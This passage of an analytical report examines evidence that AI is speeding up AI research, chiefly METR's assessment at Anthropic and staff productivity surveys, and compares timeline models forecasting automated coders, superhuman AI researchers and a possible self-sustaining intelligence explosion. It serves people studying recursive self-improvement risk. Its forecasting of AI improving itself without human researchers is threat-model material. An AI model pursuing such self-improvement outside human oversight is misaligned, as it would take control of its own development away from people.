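| Algorithmic progress | 1.4x |
| Capability progress | 1.2x |

*My picture of the present in AI* similarly estimates that a 1.6x speed-up in engineering made AI progress only about 1.15 times as fast.

### What the companies and their staff report

Most of the published figures are for coding or labour. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that by the second quarter of 2026 each engineer was contributing eight times as many lines of code per day, and called this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". A July 2026 METR note suggests two reasons. AI may write more than twice as many lines as a person would for the same function. It may also speed people up more than 20x on minor programs that nobody would have written before, and that are worth only 5% to 20% as much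 as normal code. If AI makes such code 20 times as fast to write and it is worth a tenth as much, the value produced per hour only doubles.

Surveys of Anthropic's staff give large numbers too. In February 2026, researchers put the median gain from Claude Opus 4.6 at 2x, and for Claude Mythos the average was 4x, according to Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* By October, staff using the best internal model reported about 12x, double what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

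There are good reasons to doubt the absolute size of the reported productivity gains. Todd points to a METR study in which software engineers greatly overestimated how much more productive AI had made them. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and objected to the staff survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions. A claim of 4x is also stronger than it sounds. According to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, it means the company would benefit as much from its AI as from having every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour, including meetings and thinking. Greenblatt estimated the true gain in labour productivity at about 1.6x.

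Other measures track how much of the work AI does, not how much it speeds the work up. On Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, Claude led almost none of the company's AI research early in 2026 and about a quarter in August, under human supervision. If that quarter took no human time and the rest went no faster, research would speed up by a third. The real effect could be larger, since AI also helps with the other three quarters, or smaller, since supervision takes time. OpenAI's "automated research intern" is even harder to translate into a speedup, because the claim is about the kind of task the system can do, not the time it saves.

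The median OpenAI researcher's spending on agents rose abruptly, from roughly $150 a day in July to $600 a day in August. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, guesses that the jump began when staff got access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra. If he is right, a better model can change how researchers work within weeks, though higher spending on agents isn't evidence that research went any faster.

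### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the best evidence on the speed of capability progress, the last and smallest of the three quantities. METR staff worked inside the company from 12 August to 29 October, with what they call unprecedented access to its data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, and that METR accepted free tokens but no payment.

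According to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and data on algorithmic efficiency, training compute, headcount, code volume and spending on running agents. METR also interviewed about 15 key staff. Anthropic withheld a small amount of information it considered too sensitive.

The main published measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Based on this and its other evidence, METR judges that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised by a true figure of 1.3x or 3x.

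METR's estimate depends partly on models that the public hasn't seen, three of which Anthropic finished training between July and October. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the estimate is higher than the 1.7x acceleration given in Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 because it includes the newer models. Zvi reports that September's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the acceleration at 1.5x or more. These figures are consistent with a pace that was still rising, but they all come from the same company's index, so they aren't independent confirmation.

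METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. 80,000 Hours adds that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but can't explain why it has lasted. Progress also sped up around when Claude became able to write code for hours on its own, which is consistent with AI being the cause. Interviewees described AI mainly as an assistant, with early signs of autonomous research. One said that people could "spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks".

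METR also looked for anything that would stop progress within the next 12 months, such as limits on algorithms, training compute, experiments or data. It found no convincing sign of a major bottleneck, but its understanding changed several times as it got more information, and it has little confidence in this conclusion.

Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and it removed most of the evidence METR considered most informative, including the main reasons for the 80% figure. As a result, readers can't tell how much of that figure is measurement and how much is guesswork. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make the work harder to check, but argues in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the details would give other developers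 a road map for going faster.

Anthropic has since moved towards METR's view. Its safety policy sets a threshold at which AI doubles the speed of progress, and in August the company reported a speedup of less than twofold. METR calculated 1.97 from the company's private figures, and concluded in its review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report (2026) that Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed the threshold. According to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic stated in a later filing for its stock market listing that it has crossed the threshold. The listing might give Anthropic a reason to report fast progress, but crossing the threshold also commits it to expensive security measures.

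### What a doubling implies about researchers

Doubling capability progress requires a much larger labour uplift, for the same reason that a tenfold coding uplift produces little progress. Ajeya Cotra, who is employed by METR but took no part in its assessment, works backwards from METR's result in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026).

If better algorithms caused the whole doubling, algorithmic progress must have become about 2.5 to 3 times as fast, because growth in training compute didn't speed up. She widens this to 2x to 3x to allow for uncertainty. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, the labour uplift is the square of that, or 4x to 9x. She then raises it to perhaps 10x, because a year of faster research has already used up many of the easier ideas.

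In its July note, METR expected a labour uplift of only 3.5x to make overall research twice as fast. The two estimates probably refer to different steps. In Greenblatt's equation, 3.5 times the labour doubles the speed of algorithmic progress, which makes capability progress only about 1.5 times as fast.

Cotra finds it striking that her 10x is so close to the 12x that Anthropic's staff reported, but the agreement could be luck. When staff reported 4x for Mythos, Greenblatt's estimate was 2.5 times lower. The same discount would reduce 12x to about 5x, and the chain from labour to capability would then give progress 1.7 times as fast. So even a heavily discounted survey is compatible with a large acceleration. The discount may also have been too heavy, because Greenblatt now says he was seriously wrong to expect a speed-up of 1.15x to 1.3x this year.

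### Other explanations for the acceleration

Toby Ord argues that the benchmark scores show a one-time jump more than a lasting change of pace. Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off gain. After adjusting for that gain, he estimates that progress is only 1.4 times as fast. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* had raised the same possibility when Mythos Preview appeared, citing leaked information about a new class of larger models. If so, progress should slow again once compute returns to its trend. According to 80,000 Hours, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replies that the scores are only the unredacted part of METR's case. That is a fair reply, but only people who have seen the redacted part can judge how strong it is.

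The effect also looks smaller when other developers' models are included. METR's estimate falls to 1.4x, according to Bot Mutiny, and ranges from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on the method. Anthropic may have been catching up after a slow start, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. The public frontier has risen about 15 points a year on Epoch's index since 2024, with no sign of a doubling. Catching up therefore seems likely to explain some of Anthropic's gain, although the public data excludes the newest internal models.

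Tadepalli accepts that Anthropic has sped up but disputes how much of the speedup comes from AI. A company whose researchers get faster has a strong incentive to buy more chips for experiments, since their new ideas would otherwise have to wait to be tested. When he counts this rise in research compute as a separate cause, AI's share drops below half. In a simple version of the calculation, labour and research compute grow by the same factor. Labour then accounts for 55% of the gain on a logarithmic scale under Greenblatt's equation, and multiplying this by METR's 80% puts AI's share at 44%.

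METR's finding about training compute doesn't answer this, because experiments use a different part of the company's chips. But Tadepalli's argument starts from what Anthropic had reason to do, while METR saw figures for what it actually did. If Anthropic bought the extra chips because of AI's help, they are part of the loop in a broad sense. They still cost money, and a company can't keep increasing its chip purchases as easily as it can copy a program.

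For each of these readings, the table gives the factor by which AI itself sped up Anthropic's progress. For example, if the pace doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would have been 1.2 times the old one, and AI multiplied that by 1.7.

| Reading | Pace, compared with before October 2025 | AI's share of the increase | Factor due to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, central estimate | 2x | 80% | 1.7x |
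| METR, low end | 1.3x | 80% | 1.2x |
| METR, high end | 3x | 80% | 2.1x |
| Ord's pace, METR's share | 1.4x | 80% | 1.3x |
| METR's pace, Tadepalli's share | 2x | under 50% | under 1.3x |

Most estimates of how much AI speeds up AI research fall between 1.2x and 2x. Even a 1.2x speedup would matter for forecasts if it continues.

### Harder ideas and scarce experiments

Whether this speedup continues depends first on diminishing returns. In Whitfill and colleagues' equation, a steady pace of algorithmic progress requires research effort that keeps growing, and twice the pace requires twice the growth rate. This holds whether research effort means compute alone or also includes people and AI. If research effort has grown 2.5x a year and kept efficiency growing 3x a year, then doubling that exponential rate to 9x a year and keeping it there would require effort to grow 6.25x a year. If hiring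 and new chips still supply 2.5x, AI must multiply effort by another 2.5x every year. An assistant that made everyone three times as fast and then stopped improving would speed up progress at first, but the effect would gradually fade.

Agents may also run out of problems they can solve. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent improving an algorithm to a robot picking the low-hanging fruit in an orchard. In this model, large gains in the first year are weak evidence of how much the agent can add in the second, unless it also becomes more capable.

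METR tested AI agents on a public contest to train a small language model faster, where people had already found many of the easier improvements. It gave six models up to $10,000 each to improve on a recent record, and they made only small contributions, according to The Decoder. The task was also hard for people, who needed about 16 hours of work for every 1% of improvement, by METR's very uncertain estimate. The trial used models from before the summer, and the newer internal ones may do better.

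A limited supply of computing power for experiments could slow the loop even if ideas are plentiful. In Greenblatt's equation, ten times the labour with the same research compute makes algorithmic progress 3.5 times as fast. But if each idea needs a fixed amount of compute to test, and the chips are already busy, faster researchers add untested ideas without speeding up progress. A comparison of how AI companies responded to changes in the relative cost of staff and chips did not settle which case is closer to the truth.

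AI companies' compute has grown by orders of magnitude more than their staff, and neither has become a hard limit, which gives some reason for optimism about the loop. The argument is weaker if progress depends on the number of experiments close to the size of the best models. Those models have grown along with the supply of chips, so the number of large experiments a company can run has changed much less. Better researchers could still get more out of each experiment by stopping the hopeless ones early or learning more from small models.

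AI may also improve only some parts of the process, which limits the overall gain. Suppose training requires two computations that use equal amounts of compute, and AI cuts one of them to a tenth. The total falls to 55% of what it was, a gain of 1.8x, by the same arithmetic as with coding. Some parts can also improve only so far. Software that uses half of a chip's theoretical speed can at most double its efficiency. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham and eight other economists, predicts "growth spurts" for this reason, in which AI quickly improves whatever is easy to optimise and then progress slows until it can improve the rest.

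### How strong the loop would have to be

Cunningham and colleagues avoid asking whether recursive self-improvement has begun, since AI already contributes to its own development. They ask when acceleration would become self-sustaining, meaning that progress would keep getting faster even if human staff, training compute and other outside inputs stopped growing. The condition is that three quantities multiply to more than one:

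return to research × effect of capability on research × effect of algorithms on capability > 1

The return to research is how fast algorithms improve for a given growth in research effort. In steady growth, it equals the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, so companies could calculate it from their own records. The middle term is how much more productive research becomes when models improve, and the last term is how much models improve when algorithms do.

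If the product is below one, each round of improvement leads to a smaller one, and progress slows unless other inputs keep growing. If it is exactly one, growth stays exponential, and if it is above one, growth accelerates. Automating all AI research is therefore not enough for an explosion, because the difficulty of finding new ideas could increase faster than the automated researchers improve.

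Cunningham and colleagues find that AI progress becomes self-sustaining acceleration if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate from uplift reported among AI engineers that the figure has been about 9% since coding agents appeared, and that it is rising. The feedback loop is therefore about 0.6 times as strong as self-sustaining acceleration requires.

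The 9% could easily be wrong. It is based on reported uplift, which METR considers weak evidence, and engineers' gains overstate the gain for research as a whole. Cunningham and Whitfill call the calibration "very loose" in their METR note and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

The November evidence makes a fairly strong loop more believable, because METR had access to the pace of progress itself and to far more than engineers' opinions. But a doubled pace doesn't mean that the product has passed one. Suppose hiring and new chips alone would raise capability by ten points a year. If the strength of the loop is 0.5, those ten points make research productive enough to add another five, which add two and a half more, and so on, for a total of twenty. A loop at half the critical strength therefore doubles the pace and leaves it there. In general,

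long-run pace = pace without the loop / (1 − strength)

If the strength is 0.6, as estimated in September, the pace would eventually be 2.5 times as fast. METR's central estimate that AI multiplied progress by 1.7 implies a strength of about 0.4. The lowest factors in the table imply about 0.2 and the highest a little over 0.5, so all of these values are well below one.

These values assume that the loop has had time to settle, and a year may be too short for that. If AI's contribution has only recently grown, the pace of progress may not fully reflect it yet. METR says its estimate may be too low, in part because there are signs that some growth rates have risen further. But a sudden improvement in the tools, such as Mythos, could also push the pace above its long-run level until researchers run out of easy gains.

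The staff polls are also inconclusive. Reported uplift rose from about 6x to 12x in roughly four months. That is an increase of 15% per index point, at the threshold, if Anthropic's best model gained five points on the index in that time, or 7% if it gained ten. Both percentages are for labour alone, and research as a whole would have gained less.

Another year or so of data on the pace of progress would provide the clearest evidence. If the feedback strength stays near 0.5, Anthropic's progress should remain about twice as fast as in 2025. If it passes one, the pace should keep climbing even without faster growth in staff and chips. Forecasters who predict a date by extrapolating the recent rise in uplift are in effect assuming that the feedback strength will keep increasing.

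### Faster at what

Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish the narrow abilities that improve algorithms, which are all the loop needs, from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. AI could become very good at making training more efficient, and the resulting models could be much better at programming and mathematics, without a similar gain in work that is hard to check or has little data. Progress in programming and mathematics might spill over to that work, but the loop doesn't guarantee that it will.

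METR's result has the same restriction, since the AECI consists of tasks with checkable answers. According to 80,000 Hours, METR notes that AI's mathematics scores haven't started rising much faster even though AI has begun to solve famous open problems, so an index can miss progress on the hardest problems. For forecasts of top-expert-level AI, the larger risk is that the index overstates progress in work that is harder to check. Anthropic's newest models may have made two years' worth of progress at improving a training program but only one year's worth at running a lawsuit.

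## How one model combines the parts into a date

The AI Futures Model is the most detailed public attempt to combine compute, algorithms, coding ability and the feedback from AI research into a date for TED-AI. AI Futures published it on December 31, 2025. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) counts 33 parameters in the model. Its builders say they have data for only some of these and that the rest are intuitive guesses. The dates therefore depend on each forecaster's guesses, and two people using the same model can get dates that are years apart.

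### The cycle inside the model

The forecaster first supplies the compute and the number of human researchers that a leading AI company will have in each future year. Compute growth slows down in these inputs. By METR's approximation, it is 2x a year in 2030 and falls gradually to 1.25x by 2058. The model then repeats the same steps as simulated time passes:

1. AI does a share of the coding tasks, and this share grows with its effective compute. Human programmers and AI agents together supply the company's coding labour.
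2. Coding labour and experimental compute determine how many experiments the company can run.
3. The number of experiments multiplied by research taste gives the total research effort. A company that chooses its experiments twice as well gets twice as much out of the same number.
4. Research effort makes the algorithms more efficient.
5. Efficiency multiplied by training compute gives the new level of effective compute, and the cycle starts again with more capable AI.

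Step 4 uses much the same equation as Whitfill and colleagues' model, with total research effort in place of experimental compute. The exponent β describes how much harder further improvements become to find as algorithms improve. If β were 0.5, a company whose algorithms had become 100 times as efficient would need ten times as much research effort to keep improving them at the same rate.

The share of coding tasks in step 1 follows an S-shaped curve that levels off at 105% by default, so that it crosses 100% at a definite level of effective compute. A curve with a ceiling of 100% would still be at about 95% at that level. It would never reach 100%, so people would always do some of the coding better than AI, which the builders think is unrealistic. METR calls the 105% figure somewhat arbitrary. The ceiling matters because the last few tasks hold back all the others. In the model, a company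 can't make up much for the tasks AI does badly by having it do more of what it does well.

The forecasters run the cycle many times, each time drawing the parameters at random from ranges they find plausible, and take the median date across all the runs.

### Three ways to place the automated coder

The calculation requires a level of effective compute at which AI becomes an automated coder. The original version estimated this level from METR's time horizons. It converted the trend over time into a trend over effective compute, then extended that trend until the horizon reached the length the forecaster thought necessary for an automated coder.

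In April 2026 Kokotajlo lowered the time horizon he required from three years to one, at 80% success, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, according to AI Futures. A horizon a third as long takes 1.6 fewer doublings to reach, which brings the date forward about six months at the four months per doubling he assumed. The predicted date also depends heavily on whether doubling times get shorter. METR found that changing only the parameter for this could move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

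The August version of the model added revenue as an alternative. So far, the annualised revenue of the leading AI developer has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The forecasters extend that relationship and guess how much the company would be earning when it first had an automated coder. At the index's recent pace of 15 points a year, revenue would keep growing tenfold a year, but they expect growth to slow and use five- to sevenfold. If the company needed to earn ten times today's revenue, it would get there in 14 to 17 months. A hundred times would take twice as long.

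The revenue that would correspond to an automated coder is no clearer than the time horizon that would. Revenue can also rise without a company's models getting any better at programming, for example when the company moves chips from research to serving customers or raises its profit margin.

The forecasters give the most weight to coding uplift because they are more confident about how large it would be at the automated-coder level. However, present uplift is harder to measure than a time horizon.

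### The uplift method, worked through

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* includes a simple version with only three parameters. It assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Subtracting one isolates AI's contribution, because an uplift of 1 means that AI has no effect. If uplift rises from 1.1x to 1.2x, programmers are only 9% faster than before, but AI's contribution has doubled. The waiting time is then

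waiting time = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) / (present uplift − 1))

In August 2026, Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2x, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20x. AI's contribution is the uplift minus 1, so it had to grow from 1 to 19. That takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028.

The next table compares this with a slower and a faster case, both with the same 20x requirement. The slow case starts from 1.2x, the top of the range that METR found in a study of programmers, and uses an invented doubling time of eight months. The fast case starts from the 4x that Anthropic's staff reported in April.

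| Present uplift | Doubling time | Doublings needed | Wait | Automated coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2x | 8 months | 6.6 | 53 months | January 2031 |
| 2x | 5 months | 4.2 | 21 months | May 2028 |
| 4x | 3.5 months | 2.7 | 9 months | May 2027 |

Starting from Kokotajlo's figures, lowering present uplift to 1.2x adds about a year to the wait, as does lengthening the doubling time to eight months. Raising the requirement from 20x to 32x, the median in the full model, adds less than four months. This small effect is an advantage over using time horizons, where plausible requirements differ by more than a factor of a thousand.

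The doubling time of 3.5 months comes from the same staff surveys. Reported uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, so AI's contribution, the uplift above 1x, grew twelvefold from 0.25 to 3. Taken literally, this is a doubling every two months. But the last survey asked about Claude Mythos Preview, which was well above Anthropic's long-term trend. The forecasters therefore counted the increase as if Mythos had come out when the trend would have produced a model that good, which lengthens the period from seven months to about a year. Kokotajlo chose five months as his median partly out of deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought the pace was slower.

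If staff exaggerate AI's contribution by the same factor every time, the doubling time is unaffected but the starting point is too high. On the fast trend, the 12x that Anthropic's staff reported in October is less than one doubling short of the required 20x, which puts the automated coder in January 2027. Discounting the 12x to about 5x, in line with Greenblatt's lower estimate for Mythos, moves the date to June. Survey figures need a correction like this before they are compared with the 20x requirement, because the 20x refers to a real increase in speed.

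The full model uses the same evidence less directly. The forecaster enters the present uplift, how fast AI's contribution is doubling, and how the difficulty of coding tasks varies. These inputs determine the shape of the automation curve, and the required effective compute is the level at which the curve reaches 100%. In the full model, the doubling time shrinks as AI approaches full automation. The simple method leaves out this change and AI's effect on the pace of research.

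All three methods gave Kokotajlo much the same date, and he took this as some reason for confidence because he had guessed the parameters without calculating the results. But he made all the guesses himself, and the methods share the same projections of compute and researchers. The forecasters also acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, and that Lifland looked at the results of the simple uplift method before choosing his uplift parameters. The agreement would be better evidence if three separate groups had each used one method.

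### From coding to all expert work

An automated coder can carry out any experiment quickly but may choose the wrong ones. The model's next milestone is therefore a superhuman AI researcher (SAR), which a company would prefer to a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

How long this takes depends mainly on how good AI's research taste is when it automates coding, and how fast it improves after that. The model assumes that taste improves by the same amount each time effective compute grows by a given factor. AI replaces the researchers whose taste is worse than its own, and the company's overall taste is the average of everyone who remains. This has little effect while AI replaces only the weakest researchers, but the effect grows once AI passes most of them. Lifland's median estimate in August was that a top researcher gets four times as much out of the same experiments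 as a typical one, up from 3.7 times.

He also raised his estimated rate of improvement in AI's research taste by about a tenth, because of a forthcoming evaluation by P-Zero Research. Its preliminary results suggest that Claude Opus 5 already matches human experts at research taste on tasks with checkable answers. That may not carry over to open-ended research, where the reviewers of two AI-written papers found that the agents kept dropping their best ideas.

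After the SAR, AI improves itself without human researchers. Progress accelerates if AI's taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find. Otherwise, progress slows until the company gets more compute. The simulations range from superintelligence within months to an acceleration that fades. With Lifland's December 2025 parameters, superintelligence followed the automated coder within a year in 26% of runs and within three years in 43%. He raised these to 30% and 60% in his own forecast. TED-AI would come somewhat earlier than superintelligence, since the project's definition of superintelligence requires AI to surpass the best people by a wide margin.

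The model places TED-AI on this path by very roughly converting research ability into general ability. In effect, it assumes that AI that becomes extremely good at AI research will also be able to do everyone else's work, or will soon develop AI that can. This is plausible for work that consists of reasoning from documents, but less convincing for the litigator's work, because nobody has recorded what the litigator knows about judges and clients, and a better training algorithm can't learn it from data that doesn't exist. The model has no parameter that would show the delay if such work took AI an extra two years to master.

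In August 2026 the forecasters corrected an omission that had made the last steps too fast. Earlier versions let a better algorithm improve AI as soon as researchers found it, but a company has to train a model with the new algorithm before it benefits. If training takes three months and algorithms improve 3x a year, the newest model is about 1.3 times less efficient than the latest research would allow. If AI researchers instead doubled efficiency every month, it would be eight times less efficient. The correction therefore makes little difference to the date of the automated coder but reduces the chance of a very rapid explosion afterwards.

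The forecasters adjust the results by hand for what the model still leaves out:

- **Hardware and the wider economy.** The model doesn't let AI design better chips, build factories faster or speed up the economy that pays for them. Including this would make TED-AI follow the automated coder sooner.
- **Data.** The model assumes that training data improve in step with algorithms. Lifland thinks that modelling data separately would delay the automated coder a little, at least where AI can't easily produce its own training material.
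- **Unknown steps in sequence.** Real AI research has many more stages than the model, and some may have to wait for others. The training time missing until August was one example.

Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, put numbers on these two factors. To allow for AI's effect on hardware, he capped the time from automated coder to TED-AI at two, five or ten years, or left it uncapped, each with equal probability. To allow for unknown steps, he gave each run a 25% chance of taking at least six months. Both adjustments are guesses, but they show that the forecasters don't take the model's output as their forecast.

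In January 2026, Lifland adjusted the model's dates in opposite directions. According to AI Futures, he put the automated coder a year and a half later than the model's date and TED-AI a year and a half earlier, which left about three years between the two milestones. Kokotajlo expected a gap of only about one year.

### An alternative with eight parameters

Thomas Kwa of METR thought that the AI Futures Model was hard to understand and far too sensitive to time horizons, so he built a smaller one in about 15 hours. It has no time horizon and doesn't treat research taste separately from coding. Its main quantity is the share *f* of AI research tasks that AI can do:

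log(f / (1 − f)) = v × (log of effective compute − log of the level at which f is 50%)

AI does its share so quickly that people's time is the only limit on labour. If AI does half of the tasks, people can spend twice as much time on each of the rest, and if it does 99%, they can spend a hundred times as much. The parameter *v* is how easily gains in effective compute turn into automation. Kwa's range for it means that going from 50% to 73% takes somewhere between 4.5 and 67 times as much effective compute.

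A rough version of the calculation uses the middle of Kwa's ranges. AI could do about 37.5% of the tasks in January 2026, and reaching 99% takes about two million times as much effective compute. Kwa estimates that algorithms improve 5x a year, and compute grows 2.6x, so effective compute grows 13x a year. If that rate stays constant, AI reaches 99% after five years and eight months, in the autumn of 2031. Kwa's simulations also include slower compute growth after 2029, diminishing returns and the extra labour from automation, and their median is 2032.

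Kwa made several assumptions that push his date later, including that automation never reaches 100% and that time horizons can't grow superexponentially. He still got a date in the early 2030s, which suggests that the larger model's early dates don't require its most disputed assumptions. But his model covers only AI research, not fields like law or medicine, so a forecaster who wanted a date for TED-AI would have to add the time between automating AI research and reaching TED-AI. The 2032 date is also from February, before most of the year's evidence on uplift.

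### How the medians have moved

The table shows the median dates that Kokotajlo and Lifland published for each milestone. Their definition of AGI is the same as TED-AI.

| Forecast from | Automated coder, Kokotajlo | Automated coder, Lifland | TED-AI, Kokotajlo | TED-AI, Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | – | 2030 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | – | – | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | late 2029 | early 2032 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
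| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | – | – |

Lifland's April 2025 coding date is for a "superhuman coder", a somewhat stronger milestone. The TED-AI dates for April 2026 come from applying the shift of about a year and a half that the forecasters announced.

Both men moved their forecasts later during 2025. Kokotajlo moved from 2027 to 2028 in February, when Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic persuaded him that AI would still lack important abilities after doing well on benchmarks. By August he had moved to the end of 2029, after a conversation with Greenblatt, and by November he said "around 2030" because events were moving more slowly than in the *AI 2027* scenario. Lifland moved to 2033 in July after correcting mistakes in the old model and seeing evidence that AI could slow programmers down. He then moved to 2035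 because of the first results from the new model.

The new model's date for full automation of coding was three to five years later than its predecessor's. Most of that change came from a different view of how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding, and the forecasters said this had affected them more than any new evidence had. Kokotajlo was uneasy about the result because he felt an automated coder could not be more than five years away, given how far AI had come in the previous five. But he decided the model was more likely to be right than his intuition.

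In April 2026, new measurements led Kokotajlo and Lifland to move their forecasts earlier, reversing the previous shift. METR's revised test and its results for newer models showed time horizons growing faster, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he required. Meanwhile, coding agents had become much more popular, and Claude Code's annualised revenue had passed $2.5 billion nine months after its release.

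In August the uplift and revenue methods moved the dates forward again. Kokotajlo's weighted result from all three methods was about a month later than his published median of November 2027. He subtracted the extra month because his separate comparison of events with *AI 2027* suggested an earlier date. Halstead, publishing a forecast for the first time, chose January 2029.

The forecasters disagree about late dates more than these medians suggest. Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance of an automated coder by April 2030, whereas Lifland didn't reach 90% until October 2070. The model gave Halstead a 70% chance by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this overconfident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%, partly to allow for errors nobody had thought of. He also worried that AI's honesty and reliability might improve more slowly than its technical skill and limit how much coding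 a company could hand over. His figures leave a one in five chance that coding alone, the easier part of the path to TED-AI, is not fully automated until after the 2029 to 2035 range.

### The revision of November 2026

METR's finding that AI had greatly sped up Anthropic's progress led to the largest change. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) announced in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now thought an SAR would probably arrive in 2027. Their individual estimates of the chance that TED-AI would arrive before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much. In August, Kokotajlo, who was the most confident of early dates, had given even odds of an SAR before 2029, and Lifland's median had been around 2030.

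They supported the new dates with several calculations:

| Method | Date of the SAR |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs in which AI speeds up progress 1.7x by November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Straight-line extension of the recent improvement in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extra uplift per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, rising at the recent rate | July or December 2027 |
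| Anthropic's records of how much research AI automates | late 2027 |
| Exponential growth of labour uplift reported by staff | mid-2028 |

Extrapolating the trend in research taste is in some ways the most persuasive method, because it doesn't assume that progress will speed up. If AI's taste keeps improving at its recent pace, it will reach the level of the best researchers in 2027. That date still depends on an estimate of how good AI's taste is today. In the filtered runs of the full model, AI's taste typically matched a median researcher's by September 2026. If its taste on open-ended problems is much worse than that, the two earliest estimates are both too early.

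The filtered version also treats METR's result as exact. Before the report came out, even Kokotajlo's version of the model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would speed up progress by 1.7x or more in November. When a measurement contradicts a model this badly, either could be wrong. To illustrate with invented figures, METR might report such a large speed-up half the time if it were real and a tenth of the time if it weren't. A forecaster who fully trusted the model and started at 4% should then put the chance that the speed-up is real at 17%, while one who distrusted the model and started at 20% should put it at 56%.

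Lifland and colleagues mainly blamed the model and looked for its faults, but reached no firm conclusion. There is good reason to suspect the model, because when they replaced the *AI 2027* model they reduced the speed-up before full automation, and that reduction accounted for most of the delay they announced in December 2025. If METR is right, they reduced it too much. When they also required the runs to show a speed-up of only 1.2x in May, the dates became somewhat later, because runs that reach 1.7x by way of 1.2x tend to grow more slowly than the others.

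The table's methods are less independent than they look, because most of them use figures from Anthropic, either its staff surveys, its automation records or the data METR saw there. A mistake in how the company measures its own progress would affect several rows. Kokotajlo and his colleagues wrote quickly because they thought the subject urgent. They warned that the modelling might contain errors but doubted that these would change the main conclusion.

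Other forecasters have moved in the same direction but not as far. Zvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* puts the chance of an SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but Zvi would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028 without a slowdown. Naam, by contrast, thinks the project's recent forecasts conflict with the record of real work at OpenAI and Google. Even among the forecasters who made the revision, one gives TED-AI only a 35% chance of arriving before 2028.

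## How far the date moves when an input changes

Some inputs move a forecast by months and others by years. A simple calculation, made for this report rather than taken from a published forecast, shows which are which. It starts from the 80% time horizon of 16 minutes that Naam derived from OpenAI's records of real research tasks in October 2026. It then finds when the horizon would reach one working month, or 167 hours. That is about 626 times as long, so the horizon has to double 9.3 times.

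If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every 3.6 months, METR's latest estimate for its benchmark tasks, it reaches one month in July 2029. With METR's older estimate of seven months, it reaches one month in March 2032, and with a hypothetical doubling time of 11 months, in April 2035. Changing the doubling time alone can therefore move the date across nearly the whole range from 2029 to 2035.

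These dates show how much the estimate changes with each input and are not a forecast of when AI will match top professionals. Nobody knows whether month-long tasks are long enough to show that it has, and an AI that completes 80% of month-long research tasks at a software company could still be a poor lawyer.

### One input at a time

Each row of the table changes one input and keeps the others the same.

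| Input changed | Doublings needed | 3.6 months per doubling | 7 months | 11 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.3 | July 2029 | March 2032 | April 2035 |
| Start at 9 minutes, Naam's figure for Google | 10.1 | October 2029 | September 2032 | January 2036 |
| Start at 160 minutes | 6.0 | July 2028 | April 2030 | April 2032 |
| Require one working week (40 hours) | 7.2 | December 2028 | January 2031 | June 2033 |
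| Require one working year (2,000 hours) | 12.9 | August 2030 | April 2034 | August 2038 |
| Compute growth drops from 5x to 2x a year after 2029 | 9.3 | July 2029 | March 2035 | May 2042 |

The last row uses Whitfill and colleagues' assumption that the time horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of compute. Under this assumption, each doubling takes 2.3 times as long from the end of 2029. This delays the date by three years if the doubling time before the slowdown is seven months, but comes too late to affect the date if it is 3.6 months.

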